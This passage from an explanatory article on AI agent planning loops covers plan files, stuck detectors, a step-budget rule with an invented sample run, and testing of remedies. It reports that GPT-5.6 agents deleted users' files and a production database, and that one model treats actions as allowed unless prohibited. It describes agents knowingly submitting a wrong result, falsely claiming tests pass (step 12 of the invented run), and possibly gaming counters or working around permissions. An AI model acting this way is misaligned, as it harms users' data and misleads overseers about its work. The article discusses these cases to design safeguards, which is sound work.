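Starting with a high limit made the agent explore aimlessly, and on WebVoyager it performed worse than it had with no training. With a rising limit, the agent learned to finish simple tasks first and to search and backtrack later. It also wrote less reasoning per step as its runs grew longer.

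Less reasoning isn't always better, though. One of these agents had to find a software project from 2022, noted that the one it found was from 2021, and submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest that more deliberate reasoning might prevent such mistakes.

### Written plans for long jobs

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) describes a plan file for jobs that will outlast a single context window. A new agent with no memory of the job should be able to continue from the file and the current code alone. The agent records its discoveries and decisions in the file as it works, and goes on to the next milestone without asking the user what to do.

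This is compatible with OpenAI's advice against upfront plans. That advice is about messages to the user, which can end a run, while the plan file is for the agent to use later.

OpenAI reports that a very similar plan file let Codex work for more than seven hours from one prompt, but doesn't compare such runs with runs that had no plan file. Working for a long time also doesn't show that an agent is making progress. The AI Village's agents worked for months on documents nobody needed.

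The method's rules for milestones are more convincing. Each milestone has to produce behaviour that a person can observe, and the plan has to include the command that demonstrates it and the expected output. For example, "run the auth tests and see the expiry test pass" would qualify, but "improve token handling" wouldn't. The agent also timestamps its progress entries, so a reviewer can see when progress slowed. Anthropic similarly recommends that an agent working across several context windows write tests before it starts and keep their status in a structured file.

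Keeping the file's several sections up to date can still distract the agent. If it has made its last ten edits to the file without getting another test to pass or finding anything new, it has probably fallen into a summarizing loop.

An agent fixing auth.ts doesn't need a plan file, and perhaps doesn't need a written plan at all. It should write a short plan for a job with several dependent steps, and a file with checkable milestones for a job that will go through several compactions.

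### Rules in the scaffold

A scaffold can enforce what an instruction only requests. OpenHands includes a stuck detector that is on by default and can halt a run when it finds one of five patterns:

- the same action with the same result, at least four times
- the same action ending in an error, at least three times
- at least three messages in a row with no user input or meaningful progress
- two actions that alternate for at least six cycles
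- repeated errors from a full context window

The third pattern catches the simplest planning loop, in which an agent keeps announcing what it will do. Like the rule in *DeLoop*, the detector is weaker against an agent that varies its behaviour. The detector compares thoughts as well as actions, so the same command with a newly worded thought may not count as a repeat. OpenRouter offers a similar detector and warns developers that it misses loops with changing inputs.

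A budget of steps without a change to the task state covers more of these cases. Combined with a rule about endings, it might work like this:

1. The scaffold counts steps since the last edit to a file that belongs to the task. Plans, notes and progress logs don't reset the count.
2. At 10 steps, it asks the agent for an edit, a named blocker, or a specific question that its next read will answer.
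3. At 20 steps, it pauses the run for a person to look at.
4. When the agent tries to finish, the scaffold requires an edit or a blocker that the trajectory confirms. After an edit, it also runs its own copy of the tests.

Here is an invented run of the auth.ts job under this rule:

| Step | What the agent does | Count | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests and gets three failures | 1 | – |
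| 2–6 | Reads auth.ts and four other files | 6 | – |
| 7 | Writes a plan with update_plan | 7 | – |
| 8 | Creates PROGRESS.md | 8 | – |
| 9 | Replies "Next, I'll fix the expiry check", with no tool call | 9 | Refuses the ending and asks for an edit or a blocker |
| 10 | Opens auth.ts again | 10 | Asks for an edit, a blocker or a specific question |
| 11 | Edits the expiry check | 0 | – |
| 12 | Replies that all tests pass | 1 | Runs the tests, finds one failure and returns the output |
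| 13 | Edits the refresh logic | 0 | – |
| 14 | Replies that the fix is ready | 1 | Runs the tests, which all pass, and ends the run |

None of OpenHands's five patterns occurs in this run. A scaffold without the rule would have stopped at step 9 with nothing fixed, and one without the outside check would have accepted the false claim at step 12.

The limits of 10 and 20 are arbitrary. Stretches of ten or more reads and searches are common in successful runs, so the first limit should trigger a question rather than a stop. A developer can set both limits from the longest stretches that looked unproductive in the agent's own successful runs. An agent can reset the count with a pointless edit, such as a new comment in auth.ts. The tests would still prevent it from finishing, but the scaffold also needs an overall limit on time or cost.

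Agents need to be able to report what is blocking them, because some tasks are impossible for them. If a rule accepted only edits, an agent whose source folder was read-only would use up its budget or look for a way around the permissions.

The evidence for these rules is indirect. Shen and colleagues used a "check again" prompt, which is similar to refusing to let the agent finish, and it helped a little. Automated nudges in the AI Village produced no lasting change, but a scaffold can repeat its nudge whenever the count runs out. When a task has no tests, a second agent can compare the result with the request. Anthropic finds that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than an agent that criticizes its own work.

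### What a push for action can break

In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files without being told to. The investor Matt Shumer said an agent running the model deleted almost everything on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said it wiped his production database, as Nolan reports. The agent had run "destructive integration tests" on Lemos's live data, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

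Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who explained that most of the deletions the company investigated happened when the agent had full access to the computer with no sandbox, meaning no barrier between it and the user's files. The model tried to point the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

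That mistake could have happened without any pressure to act. But OpenAI found that system prompts telling the model to be especially persistent make its destructive behaviour worse, The Decoder reports. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that it goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though rarely in absolute terms. According to eWeek, OpenAI also writes in the card that the model can treat an action as allowed unless someone has explicitly prohibited it.

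This is the clearest evidence that the remedies for planning loops carry a risk, because several of them are instructions to persist. OpenAI and Anthropic now include exceptions in their prompts. OpenAI tells GPT-6.2 to stop before destructive or irreversible actions, and its Codex prompt forbids commands that discard changes unless the user approves them. Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to check, before a restart, deletion or settings change, that the evidence supports that specific action.

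Exceptions in a prompt are not enough for an agent that can delete things. Anthropic acknowledges that its own instructions for agents that handle payments guide the model but don't enforce anything, and it recommends that a person approve each call that can move money. Similarly, a coding agent told to persist should work in a sandbox on a copy of the data, without the password to the live database.

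A milder problem is that the agent guesses when it should ask. Anthropic warns that its instruction for Fable 5.1 can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. Suppose a user writes, "People are getting logged out too soon." An agent strongly pushed to act might double the expiry time when the user only wanted to know the cause. Anthropic's prompt therefore tells the model to report its findings and stop if the user is describing a problem rather than requesting a change. OpenAI suggests giving GPT-6.2 a tool that sends the user a question while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

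Pressure to act could also make an agent start editing sooner. In the comparison of 19 coding agents, those that edited early tended to resolve fewer bugs, although differences in ability may explain that. Requiring only a useful next action, such as running a test or reading a file for a stated purpose, is safer than requiring an immediate edit.

### Checking that a remedy worked

If a developer adds an instruction after a bad run and the next run goes better, that is weak evidence that the instruction helped, because the next run might have been better anyway. If the developer tests it on tasks where the agent recently stalled, the agent's average performance on them will probably improve even without the instruction, since some of those stalls were bad luck. Testing the instruction therefore requires new runs with and without it, on the same tasks, from the same starting state and in random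 order.

The tasks should include some that the agent already finishes and some on which it ought to stop or ask. Otherwise a remedy that makes the agent charge ahead regardless will look like a success. Here are invented results for ten tasks of each kind, with ten runs per task in each condition:

| Tasks | What to count | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent often stalls | Checks passing at the end | 35% | 58% |
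| Agent usually finishes | Checks passing at the end | 84% | 83% |
| Agent should stop or ask | Runs in which it did | 90% | 62% |
| All 300 runs | Runs with changes nobody requested | 6 | 21 |
| All 300 runs | Runs with a destructive command | 0 | 0 |

The remedy gets stalled agents working and doesn't affect ordinary jobs. But it also makes the agent continue in 28 more of the 100 runs where it should have stopped or asked, so the developer should add an exception for those situations and run the comparison again. The checks have to test the finished work, because an agent under pressure to act may make more edits without making progress.

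The zeros in the last row are less reassuring than they look. If a destructive command occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}=\frac{3}{300}=1\%$$

An agent that does a thousand jobs a week could then still run about ten destructive commands a week. Ten runs of the same task also resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is greater. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 deletions as extremely rare, so a few hundred test runs would probably miss them. Tests can find common harms such as unrequested edits, but protecting against rare ones requires restricted permissions and backups.

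When a new model comes out, the developer should repeat the comparison and include a version without the old instructions. Anthropic reports that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse.
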